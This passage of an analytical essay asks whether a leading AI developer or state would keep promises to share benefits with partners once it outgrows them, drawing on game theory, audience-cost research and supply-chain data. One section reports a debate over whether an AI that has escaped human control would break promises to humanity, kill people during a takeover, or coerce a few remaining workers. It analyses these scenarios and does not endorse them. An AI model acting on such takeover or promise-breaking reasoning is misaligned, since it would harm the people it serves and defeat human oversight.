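Even a rival AI developer that sells the leader nothing can help enforce the promise, because it gives everyone else an alternative to the leader. A customer that leaves the leader in protest loses little if the rival's systems are a few months behind, but it might become uncompetitive if they are several years behind, and most customers would then stay. A longer lead therefore reduces *w* even if the onlookers' goods remain just as valuable to the leader. The rival corresponds to the honest agents waiting for work in Greif's model.

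Close rivals also help onlookers learn about breaches. Onlookers may not believe the wronged partner, since it has an interest in exaggerating. A competitor that wants the leader's customers will look for evidence of a breach and publicise it, although its claims need checking too. None of this works if the rival is no more trustworthy than the leader, or if the two agree not to take each other's business.

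### The leader's own citizens, staff and investors

People inside the leader's country or company can also punish the leader. Most of the evidence is about voters, and most of it is about threats rather than promises. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used survey experiments to test whether people punish a leader who threatens another country and then backs down. Respondents did so across a wide range of conditions, which was the first direct evidence that these penalties, called audience costs, exist.

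Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz did not compare the approval a leader loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war, so his results can't settle whether a threat is believable. They ran two large survey experiments that measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. The same objection applies to an AI leader's promise. Public annoyance can enforce it only if that annoyance would hurt the government more than paying the partner would.

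A promise to share benefits, or to leave somebody alone, also differs from a threat. Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that voters who care about consistency should punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. Takei reports that their experiment and a similar one by Kai Quek both found this effect, but that it did not appear when Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the original experiment in 2023. Whether voters punish broken promises of restraint may depend on the time and the issue.

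Voters must also find out that the leader broke the promise. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how its leader's foreign policy turned out. Even with a free press, voters would find it hard to follow a secret agreement about chips or model access.

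Even well-informed voters may not object to a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach appeared to benefit the United States. With the base numbers, a breach keeps 6 a year at home that would otherwise go abroad. Voters who share in that money have a reason to approve, unless they think the government will treat its promises to them the same way.

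The shareholders of a leading company have little reason to punish it for breaking a promise, since they benefit from what it saves. Its lenders are more likely to worry, because the company owes them money too. Staff are better placed than either to discover a breach, because some of them have to carry it out, and they can leak documents or resign. That would matter to the leader only while it still needs its staff, and AI may be taking over their work.

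### How much penalty is left

Patell and Guest think the remaining penalties are above zero but probably too small on their own to enforce a promise to give up world dominance. The promise in the base case requires a penalty of only 6.3 a year. If foreign states would still withhold 3 and the leader's own public would make it lose 2, the partner needs another 1.3 from other sources. Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures. They also think a visible sacrifice might strengthen domestic audience costs, because voters may dislike wasted resources more than a broken promise alone.

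Their formal model, which earlier showed restrained and aggressive leaders making the same pledge, has an exception. The pledge can separate the two types if an aggressive leader is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, and letting a rival catch up, that it would accept a preventive war now instead. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to the aggressive leader and the war would leave it 4 worse off. For it to refuse the pledge, the penalty for breaking the pledge must be at least 14, and the leader must think that leaving the advantage unused is at least as bad as the war. Keeping the pledge and breaking it would then both be at least as bad for it as the war, so any leader that makes the pledge must be restrained. Without that fear, a penalty of 10 would be enough to make the aggressive leader keep its word, but both types would then make the pledge, and others could learn nothing about the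 leader's character from it.

A partner cannot prudently count on more speculative onlookers to fill the gap, because nobody has a way to estimate their effect. The leader's future AI systems could read the record of how it treated its partners and cooperate less with it if it had cheated. That would add to *w* if the leader expected to need their willing cooperation and did not control their training well enough to ensure it. An unknown civilisation might also learn how the leader behaved. If the leader put the chance of this at one in a thousand, it would have to expect a yearly loss of about 6,300 from that civilisation for a payment of 6 to be protected. It would also need some reason to think that the civilisation would reward promise-keeping, and not ignore or even penalise it.

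### What a good record proves

Onlookers also judge a leader's character by its record, but even a calculating leader would have paid its partners for as long as it needed them. The record is even weaker evidence if outsiders can't see exactly what the leader does. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that a player whose conduct shows up only in imperfect public signals can't indefinitely keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew what type of player it was. Paying a partner after the keeping condition has failed is such behaviour, so the result starts to matter at about the time the leader stops needing its partners.

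A leader that underpays may lose its reputation only gradually. Suppose that auditors check each year whether the leader has paid the partner's full share. Because the accounts are complicated, an honest leader appears to have underpaid in 10 percent of years, and one that regularly underpays appears to have done so in 30 percent. Onlookers start out 95 percent sure that the leader is honest. A single bad audit lowers this only to 86 percent, since honest leaders have bad audits too, so a leader with a good reputation is tempted to underpay. If it underpays every year, it will typically have three bad audits after ten years, which lowers onlookers' confidence to about 80 percent, and six after twenty, which lowers it to about 47 percent.

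An honest leader keeps its good name in this example, so a fading reputation exposes impostors, which is good for onlookers in the long run. But after ten years of underpayment, most onlookers would still trust this leader, and by the time they stopped, it might no longer need them.

A leader's character can also change, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem*. New officials may take over with different aims, or the same officials may want more as dominance comes within reach. In their model, a rival stays peaceful only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is at most the rival's loss from a war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it attacks when that chance exceeds 10 percent, even if it is certain that the leader is sincere today.

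The effect on an ordinary partner builds up more slowly. The partner described earlier delivers only if it thinks payment is at least 50 percent likely. Suppose it is certain that the leader is honest now, but each year there is an 8 percent chance that the leader permanently becomes a calculating one. The chance that the leader is still honest is 51 percent after eight years and 47 percent after nine. The partner should therefore refuse any promise that comes due in nine years or more and that only an honest leader would keep.

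If calculating leaders were as likely to become honest as honest leaders were to become calculating, the chance that the leader is honest would never fall below one half, and this partner would go on accepting. Changes of government sometimes bring in more scrupulous people, but Patell and Guest expect adversaries to assume a change for the worse, because no official has ever held power on this scale and so none has a record of handling it well. They think continuing diplomacy can help a little, since each new round of talks gives the other side new evidence about the current leaders.

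A partner could also look at how the leader treats parties it already does not need, such as former suppliers or small states with nothing to offer. Because the sums are small, a leader that expects others to be watching may treat these parties well just to protect its reputation. But if it cheats them anyway, its partners can expect the same once it no longer needs them.

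## Whether abundance makes the promise cheap to keep

So far the cost of keeping the promise, *c*, has stayed at 6 while everything that could outweigh it has shrunk. But the AI that lets the leader do without its partners should also make it much richer, so a payment that is a real sacrifice today might then hardly matter. If keeping the promise cost next to nothing, even a weak motive would be enough for the leader to keep it.

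Greater wealth alone doesn't make the keeping condition hold, because it shrinks both sides. Suppose the leader values its resources *logarithmically*, which means that each doubling is worth the same to it however much it already has. For a leader with 1,000 units, giving up 6 lowers that value by about 0.006, and a delivery of 10 raises it by about 0.01. For a leader with a million units, both changes are about a thousand times smaller, so their ratio is almost the same.

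Growth can even hurt the partner, because the leader will be richer when next year's delivery arrives and will care less about 10 units. If δ covers only impatience and the leader's wealth grows by a fraction *g* each year, the condition becomes 6 ≤ 9.5/(1 + g), which fails once wealth grows by more than about 58 percent a year. The partner avoids this problem only if its deliveries gain value as fast as the leader's economy grows. Once the leader needs nothing more from anyone, even a tiny sacrifice is too much. Abundance can therefore help keep the promise only if the leader has a reason to keep it that doesn't fade as it gets richer.

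### Drexler's argument

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that abundance weakens greed, first in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and later in an article of the same title in his newsletter, AI Prospects. He starts with two parties dividing a fixed total, so one can gain only what the other loses. Say the total is 1 and each holds 0.5. If the total grows by 50 percent, both can gain, but a party that takes 90 percent leaves the other with 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90 percent, the other still gets 100, two hundred times what it had.

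Assuming logarithmic value makes it possible to calculate the size of the temptation. The last column of the table assumes that a party whose grab fails keeps only what it started with.

| Growth of the total | Gain from an even split | Gain from taking 90% | Chance of failure at which the grab stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

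After modest growth, taking 90 percent is worth more than twice as much as a fair share. After enormous growth it is worth only about 9 percent more, and a small risk of failure outweighs the difference. Drexler adds that greed creates this risk because other parties will resist, so he expects a party that tries to take everything to end up worse off.

Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that this argument works only if the party makes its choice before the growth happens. Logarithmic value treats an increase from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as equal to an increase from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people who now live on $100,000 would be far more eager for the first increase. He concludes that people judge outcomes from their current position, and that his argument needs a single decision covering the whole expansion.

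An AI leader makes its promise before the growth and has to keep it afterward. Once it is rich, 90 percent is still worth 0.59 more to it than half, the same as before, but it already has the 6.91 from growth that made this difference look trivial. If it has also become too strong to resist, the 8 percent risk is gone too.

### Sharing before anyone has won

An example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how much two rivals could gain by agreeing to share early. The United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Whichever gains a decisive strategic advantage will control 10,000, and the other will fall to 1.

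With logarithms to base 10, having 10,000 units is worth 4 and having 1 unit is worth 0. At even odds the gamble is worth 2, the same as having 100 units for certain, so each side gains from any guarantee above 100. An equal split would give each side 5,000. After setting aside 100 units for each side, the two can bargain over the remaining 9,800.

The same calculation works when one side is ahead.

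| Leader's chance of winning | Certain amount worth as much to it as the gamble | Most it would give up for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 99% of the total |
| 90% | 3,981 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9% |
| 100% | 10,000 | nothing |

The leader prefers an equal split to the gamble until its chance of winning passes about 92 percent. Even at 99 percent, it would give up almost a tenth of everything to remove the remaining risk. Self-interest therefore supports a generous promise only until the leader is almost certain to win.

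In this example, the leader gets insurance in return for its promise, because the rival also promises to share if the rival wins. A chip manufacturer that could never win can't offer that insurance, so the last row describes its position from the beginning. The calculation also assumes that somebody can enforce the split. Forethought acknowledges that a party confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong self-interested reason to defect.

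### Once the winner is known

Suppose the leader has won and holds the 10,000 units. If value is measured by the natural logarithm, the gap between winning and losing is 9.21. Giving the loser half would lower the value of the leader's holdings by ln 2, or about 0.69, which is 7.5 percent of that gap. Giving it 1 percent would lower that value by about 0.01, roughly a thousandth of the gap. The loser would then gain 100 units, ten times what it had before the contest, which is halfway from losing to winning on the logarithmic scale.

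So the leader could benefit its former rival enormously while giving up almost nothing. But it may get nothing back, in which case keeping the promise requires some motive other than self-interest that is worth at least 0.01 to it.

Sympathy is one such motive. Suppose the leader values the partner's resources on the same logarithmic scale as its own, but with a weight of *k*. Once it has given away a share *s* of the total, a little more is worth 1/(1 − *s*) to the leader if kept and *k*/*s* if given. It stops giving when these are equal, at *s* = *k*/(1 + *k*). A leader that cares a hundredth as much about its partner as about itself will give about 1 percent, whether the total is 10,000 units or 10 billion. It would give half only if it cared about both equally.

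Abundance makes that 1 percent worth far more to the partner without making the leader more willing to give 20 percent. A partner promised 20 percent needs the leader to care about the promise as well as the partner's welfare, and to care enough to accept a loss of 0.22.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that keeping people without capital as well off as they are today would take 1 percent of all wealth if the economy grew 100-fold, and 0.0001 percent if it grew a millionfold. Americans now redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, so he expects society to reach the target. He made the same point as a joke in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Because Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, Alexander joked that the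 worst that could happen to his readers under a tiny ruling class was to own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

The 2 percent is good evidence that many people have a strong enough motive to give up a small share. The 25 percent is weaker evidence for a partner, because governments collect it by law and the people who benefit can vote. A foreign state or supplier has no vote in the leader's country. Alexander's target is also low for a partner, since it only keeps people as well off as they are now, and a partner presumably gave up its chips or its own AI programme for more than that.

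### When more is always worth having

All of this depends on the leader caring less about each additional unit. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, even the early deal loses its appeal, because the gamble at even odds is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an equal split. After victory, handing over half would halve the outcome's value to the leader, instead of reducing it by 7.5 percent. If such a leader also cared somewhat about its partner, and valued the partner's resources logarithmically, it would hand over only a fixed amount, so the partner's share would shrink towards zero as the total grew.

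Companies come closer than households to valuing resources linearly. Shareholders who own small stakes in many firms want each firm to maximise its expected profit, and have little reason to want it to avoid risk. Moral goals can also be linear. Forethought points out that impartial values may grow more nearly in proportion to resources, since more resources can do more good. A leader that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people might therefore be unusually reluctant to give up a share, and would have a moral reason to break its promise.

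Most leaders probably have a mixture of aims, and the mixture matters more as they get richer. Suppose the value of *x* units is ln x + x/1,000. At 10 units, the linear part accounts for only about 1 percent of the value of an extra unit, and nobody watching the leader would notice it. At 10,000 units, it adds ten times as much as the logarithmic part, and giving away 1 percent lowers the total value by 0.11, instead of the 0.01 lost from the logarithmic part alone. The leader's ordinary wants are nearly satisfied by then, so how it spends the rest depends on what it wants without limit.

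Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. An easygoing friend's apparent lack of interest in ruling the universe proves little, he writes, because nobody has ever offered it to him. The same goes for a government that has been content with its borders.

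### Rank, control and the fear of arming a rival

Drexler thinks abundance can coexist with differences in rank. He imagines a future in which billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That would satisfy a leader that only wants to be first, since it would still be first after giving away 1 percent.

But a leader may care how far ahead it is. If it holds 10,000 units to the loser's 1 and hands over 100, its advantage falls from 10,000 to 1 to about 98 to 1. On a logarithmic scale this halves its lead, so a gift that barely affects the leader's comfort could greatly reduce its prestige. Partners may care about the gap too. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply to a scenario of the future, rejects the scenario's suggestion that a permanent underclass would be tolerable if its members were rich by 2026 standards.

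Whether abundance makes a promise easier to keep depends on what the leader promised. A fixed sum of money becomes easier to give up as the leader grows richer. Access to AI systems may also become easier to provide, because the leader can copy software without losing it, although running it uses scarce computing power. Giving others a say in how people use the systems doesn't get easier, because a vote that sometimes overrules the leader takes away the same amount of control however rich everyone is. AI Prospects concedes that the value people place on power over others remains a problem even with vast resources.

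The leader may also fear what the partner would do with its share. Under logarithmic utility, the leader loses little by giving away 100 units but a great deal by losing its position, about 9.2 in the example. An added chance of one in nine hundred that the partner would use the 100 units to overturn the leader therefore lowers the leader's expected utility as much as giving up the units does. Drexler argues that technology could make defence strong enough for one side's resources not to threaten another, but he offers no proof and calls for more investigation. Without such defence, a leader has a reason to provide medicine or pensions and withhold the AI systems, even if it promised the systems.

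A leader can also hand its partners a share and then get it back. Forethought describes how the Russian government in the 1990s gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once to a small group of insiders for trivial sums. A poor or frightened partner may likewise sell its share back to the leader for very little.

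### Would a far stronger party spare a sliver?

The sharpest dispute about small shares concerns AI systems that have escaped human control. In that dispute, the stronger party is an AI and the weaker one is humanity, so only the reasoning applies to a leader run by people.

Yudkowsky disputes the view that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so he compares an AI that wants all of the Sun's energy but spares the Earth to Bernard Arnault giving somebody $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford the gift, but Yudkowsky says that whether he makes it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. He adds that if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them.

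*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that had promised humans part of the universe wouldn't give up even a little to keep its word, because it would have no built-in sense of honour and would face no punishment. *But why would the AI kill us?* draws the same lesson from horses, arguing that the ones still around after tractors replaced them are there because some people like horses.

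Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the main reply. Keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so an extremely small motive could be enough. The notes estimate about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have such a motive, and about a 70 percent chance that the motive would exist and suffice. These are rough guesses, and a commenter who accepted the argument's form thought the AI had at most a 10 to 15 percent chance of caring even a little. Even on Redwood's figures, about half of all people would die in a takeover, partly because killing people might help the AI win.

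MIRI's side replies that caring a little isn't enough if it is the wrong kind of caring. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares an AI's feelings for people with people's feelings for nature. Even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them first.

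### Which of these reasons apply to people

Yudkowsky's point about size applies unchanged to a human leader, and his own example is a person. Wealth won't make a leader pay if it doesn't want to. A promise does help with the problem of three billion possible causes, because it singles out one of the many claims the leader could afford to meet.

His point about honour mostly doesn't apply. The MIRI writers think people keep promises even when it doesn't benefit them because a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than an instinct that switches off whenever reputation is not at stake. A human leader may therefore have the motive they think an AI would lack. But they also note that cultures differ over whether promises to strangers count, and that honour has often failed when one side was much more powerful, though some rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously. So the motive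 exists, but it is probably weakest towards a weak foreign partner.

People also share so many values that a human leader is unlikely to misunderstand what its partner wants as badly as an alien mind might. The worry about editing still applies in a milder form, because a leader that keeps its promise may attach conditions, such as changes to the partner's government or schools, and sincerely believe that this is what sharing the benefits should mean.

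Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's early promises to those a person makes at age four, which few adults feel bound to keep. New governments, by contrast, normally accept their predecessors' debts and treaties. That custom gives later officials a reason to keep promises they never made, though the reason would have to hold even in a country that no longer fears anyone.

Redwood's list of cases in which a small motive fails may fit human leaders better than AI systems. One case is impatience. Officials who face an election next year may care a great deal about money they could spend now. Another is competition. If several leaders are racing each other, a share that is tiny compared with the eventual total may be a large part of what a leader can spare this year.

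The last is neglect. Redwood Research observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of meeting tiny priorities that take few resources and differ from the rest of their work. A leader could fail a small partner this way without deciding to break its word, because no senior official has a reason to notice that the payment is late. Redwood suggests that AI systems running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

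## Which dependencies could outlast the lead

A rich leader may pay a small partner out of decency, or it may forget to. It has a firmer reason to pay while it has a *residual dependency*, something it still needs from others after it has pulled ahead. A leader could have several of these and still break its promises, because a dependency protects a promise only if it passes three tests:

- *Withholding*: somebody can stop supplying the thing because the leader broke its word, and would really do so.
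- *Replacement*: the leader cannot soon make the thing itself or get it from somebody else.
- *Seizure*: the leader cannot simply take it.

The withholding test rules out some very important dependencies. A leader needs other countries to run their nuclear reactors safely, but no government would cause a meltdown over an unpaid bill, so safe reactors add nothing to *v* or *w* in the keeping condition. The seizure test matters because *v* can't exceed what it would cost the leader to seize what it depends on. If the leader could capture and hold a mine for 5 a year, the mine's owner could not use it to enforce a payment of 6.

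The leader can keep paying for a supply while it builds a replacement plant, then stop once the plant works. The supply can therefore protect a promise for at most as long as the leader needs to replace it, and trust may fail sooner if both sides see the date coming. Mohseni gives the biological example of the microbe *Monocercomonoides*. Nearly all complex cells have mitochondria and need them, but this microbe lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the same job.

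Stockpiles also weaken a supplier's leverage. Suppose a leader that breaks its promise can draw on a stockpile of what its partner delivered, but must go without permanently once that runs out. With the base numbers, a leader that owes one instalment gains by breaking its promise only if it has at least nine years' supply. If it owes ten years of instalments at once, two years' supply is enough.

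### How soon the leader could supply itself

Independence would be most complete if AI systems needed no people at all. In a January 2026 newsletter post, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to maintain their power stations and data centres. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build somewhere to run them. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

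In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10 percent. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Six years earlier he had reported on simple delivery robots that seemed about to be everywhere, and they still aren't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to a hundred million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could make existing robots useful.

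If each median reflects a constant yearly risk *h* that the leader outgrows its partner, Cotra's forecast implies an *h* of at least 6.7 percent, and Lee's about 1.4 percent. With the base numbers, the leader would gain by paying up to five years of arrears on Cotra's timing and up to nine on Lee's. Even if Lee is right, the leader would not gain by paying a partner that had agreed to wait ten years for its share.

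Both forecasts probably overstate how long a leader run by people will need foreigners, because the leader has people of its own. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of humans. Many of these workers live abroad, but a large country could eventually train its own citizens to do their jobs. A leading company has far fewer people, so it would depend on others for longer unless its government helped.

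Once AI can do human cognitive work, industry could grow very quickly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how quickly, using the 2017 American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, since extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Robots remove that limit, and a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

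Binder expects a slower start, with the economy's output taking several years to double, because few robots exist today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, about the number of people Cotra thinks AI now depends on.

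Binder's estimate starts from the arrival of AI that can do human work, which he says might come in 2030 or 2050. It also assumes that someone in the economy knows how to make everything in the tables. The tables show how many dollars' worth of chips a car factory buys, but a country that imports its chips may have nobody who knows how to make them. Lee's doubts are mostly about this kind of knowledge and the reliability of robots, and the tables can't settle either question.

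In Binder's account, the leader's dependence on its partners rises before it falls. Early in the boom, investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, and even more people might go to work in factories. A partner that makes machine tools would then be worth more to the leader than ever, and might conclude that its position was secure. But suppose it supplies 20 of the 100 machines the leader installs each year, and the leader makes the other 80. If the leader's output doubles annually while the partner's stays the same, the partner's share falls to 1.5 percent after four years. Sytsma finds the same pattern for a rival trying to stop the leader from pulling away. The rival's efforts achieve much more while the economic gap is small, and do little once an intelligence explosion is under way.

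### Chips, memory and minerals

Most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of that business at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, and TSMC's advanced production lines were fully booked (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*). A leader that lost TSMC could not simply move its orders to Samsung.

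China's efforts suggest that replacing such a supplier is slow. According to the Taiwanese news report *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (UDN), China's three large contract chipmakers together held 8.5 percent of the market in the second quarter, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, although they had greatly expanded their capacity to make older kinds of chips. Their sales are growing, and SMIC's rose 20 percent in that quarter alone, but most of the new demand is for advanced chips, where TSMC is strongest.

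Capturing the factories might not help much either. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

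If she is right, the leader's need for chips might protect a promise for about a decade. The manufacturer could speed up its own replacement by letting the leader's AI learn from its engineers. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it would hesitate to cut off an American leader, especially on behalf of another country.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors, has three main suppliers. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix's share of second-quarter revenue at 50 percent, Samsung's at 33 percent and Micron's at 18 percent, with rounding. SK hynix had 58 percent a quarter earlier, so shares can change quickly. When several suppliers can fill the same order, each has little bargaining power, as Mohseni's model of identical groups implies.

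A shortage gives even the smallest supplier leverage. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory chips, rose 369 percent in a year while shipments rose only about 4 percent, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level. If nobody has spare output, the other suppliers can't replace one that stops selling. That supplier also loses little by refusing one customer, because others are waiting to buy. Manufacturers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond, though some traders think prices are near their peak. This leverage would end when new factories caught up with demand, or when demand fell.

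The memory makers are already using their strong position to charge higher prices and earn record profits. They have no obvious reason to risk losing a good customer to help others get a share of AI's benefits.

China has already withheld critical minerals from the United States. In December 2024 it banned exports to the country of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for American restrictions on chip technology. China put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, widened them that October, and suspended many of the measures after President Trump met President Xi at the end of the month. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on the three minerals is suspended until 27 January 2027, while licensing rules and a ban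 on sales to American military users remain. A supplier that grants relief two months at a time can make more flexible threats than the permanent break in the basic model.

China's hold on magnet rare earths comes mostly from refining. In 2024 it did 60 percent of the mining and 91 percent of the refining, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). An automated industry could build refineries elsewhere. Binder thinks the Earth has enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and since mining is only about 1 percent of output, even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. He expects only cheap oil to run short.

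Minerals might therefore protect a promise for several years, or less if the leader has built up a stockpile. Each threat to cut off supplies gives buyers a reason to find other sources, which American officials are already urging them to do. No leader could easily seize China's refineries, because China has nuclear weapons. But China has used its hold over supplies in its own disputes over chips and tariffs, and it has no reason to enforce promises made to others.

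A smaller country may have more leverage if it hosts the leader's data centres. The leader would then be in the position of the mining companies whose hosts changed the terms once the mine was built, because it would have paid for a building it can't move. The host could cut off the electricity if the leader broke its promise, and the leader would have to occupy the country to prevent that. The leader could still copy its AI models to machines elsewhere, so it would lose computing capacity but keep the technology. Based on Binder's estimate of how fast electricity generation grows, hosting might protect a promise for four to six years after automation takes off.

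Nuclear retaliation and control over chip supplies can restrain a leader that doesn't care about its reputation. Reputation matters only to a leader that wants future dealings, but the threat of a nuclear strike also deters one that wants nothing from others. That threat protects a country's survival, but not the payments it was promised over time. A state that controls an essential step in chipmaking can hold the leader back whatever the leader's record, even if no onlooker has heard of a breach. In Mohseni's model, a threat's force depends on the damage relative to the stronger party's output, so the same damage deters less as that output grows.

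### Capital and customers

Building advanced AI currently takes a lot of other people's money. The Tribune puts the combined second-quarter sales of the top contract chipmakers at $53.5 billion, and TechRadar puts third-quarter DRAM sales at nearly $200 billion. Not all of these sales were for AI, but demand from AI data centres drove much of the sales growth. Companies buying chips on this scale must pay for them from sales, savings or new investment, so a leader that frightened off its investors or customers might soon have to build less.

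Investors can withhold only new money, since the leader has already spent what they gave it. Suppose a company spends 100 a year, earns 70 from customers and raises the other 30 from investors. If investors refuse to provide more, it has to cut its spending by 30 percent. If its sales double to 140 while its spending stays at 100, it no longer needs them. But if fierce competition has pushed its spending up to 200, it needs 60 a year from investors, twice as much as before. Competition can therefore prolong this dependency, at least until one company is far enough ahead to slow down.

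Customers' threat to leave is weaker, because there are many of them and each one that leaves loses a useful product. A few large buyers, such as governments, could do more, and some may also be partners waiting for a share. The leader can't seize their future orders, though it could threaten to cut off these buyers first.

How long the leader needs customers depends on what it wants to buy with their money. A leader that buys foreign chips needs revenue, but one whose own machines produce its chips, power and robots needs much less, even if millions of people still want its products. The automated economy that Binder describes needs nothing from the rest of the economy, and most of its output is machinery, materials and energy that go back into growth. Customers would therefore lose their leverage at roughly the same time as suppliers.

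### Staff, soldiers and officials

The leader's own people can refuse to work, but software staff are already becoming easier to replace. Binder writes that researchers at the frontier AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. People who repair machines, lay cables or run chip factories will probably be needed for longer.

Workers' skills could lose value long before robots take over the physical work. Cotra and Lee imagine people with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. The leader would still need people for physical work then, but almost any willing person would do, so an expert who resigned in protest would be easy to replace.

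Cotra wants somebody to track how many people could stop working without affecting AI systems. She worries that once those systems depend on only thousands of people, an AI trying to take over would need to coerce or recruit only a few people. Similarly, a government or company can hardly force tens of millions of skilled people to work well, but it could pay or threaten a few thousand.

Workers might not gain much from a few tasks that machines can't do, either. Binder notes that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people who had lost their other tasks could move to that one. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. Workers on the remaining tasks would have leverage only if they could persuade everyone else to refuse those jobs.

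Binder argues that governments' need for soldiers and taxpayers has quietly supported political accountability, and that full automation could make every state resemble one that lives on oil money and can ignore its people. A state can conscript soldiers, but it can't be sure they will obey an order they think is wrong. Their refusal matters until machines can do the fighting, and Binder expects an automated arsenal to need fewer and fewer people to operate it. Dependence on officials could last longer, for as long as the law requires a person to sign a payment or approve an attack, but a government that controls the legislature can change the law.

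These people are more likely to use their leverage for themselves than for a foreign partner. A government that still needs them has reason to keep its promises to them on pensions and votes. A foreign supplier benefits only if enough of them care about its claim, and the evidence on audience costs gives it little reason to count on their support.

### Dangers that cross borders

Even a leader that has no use for foreign goods may need foreign governments to help contain dangers that start on their territory. An AI agent that has escaped human control could run on computers in any country. A pathogen engineered in one country could reach the leader's cities within days. Another state might build its own advanced AI in secret.

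A partner often can't credibly threaten to stop helping with these dangers, because it faces them too. Suppose that each year a country's disease monitoring is worth 10 to the leader and 8 to the country, and costs the country 3. The country will go on monitoring whether or not the leader keeps its promises, and the leader knows it. The partner has leverage only over work it wouldn't do for its own benefit, such as sending samples abroad or admitting the leader's inspectors.

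Withholding that extra work has already won a fairly poor country a better promise from richer ones. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the World Health Organization's laboratory network samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus that only it could supply, complaining that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed on a framework that linked countries' supply of viruses to a share of the vaccines.

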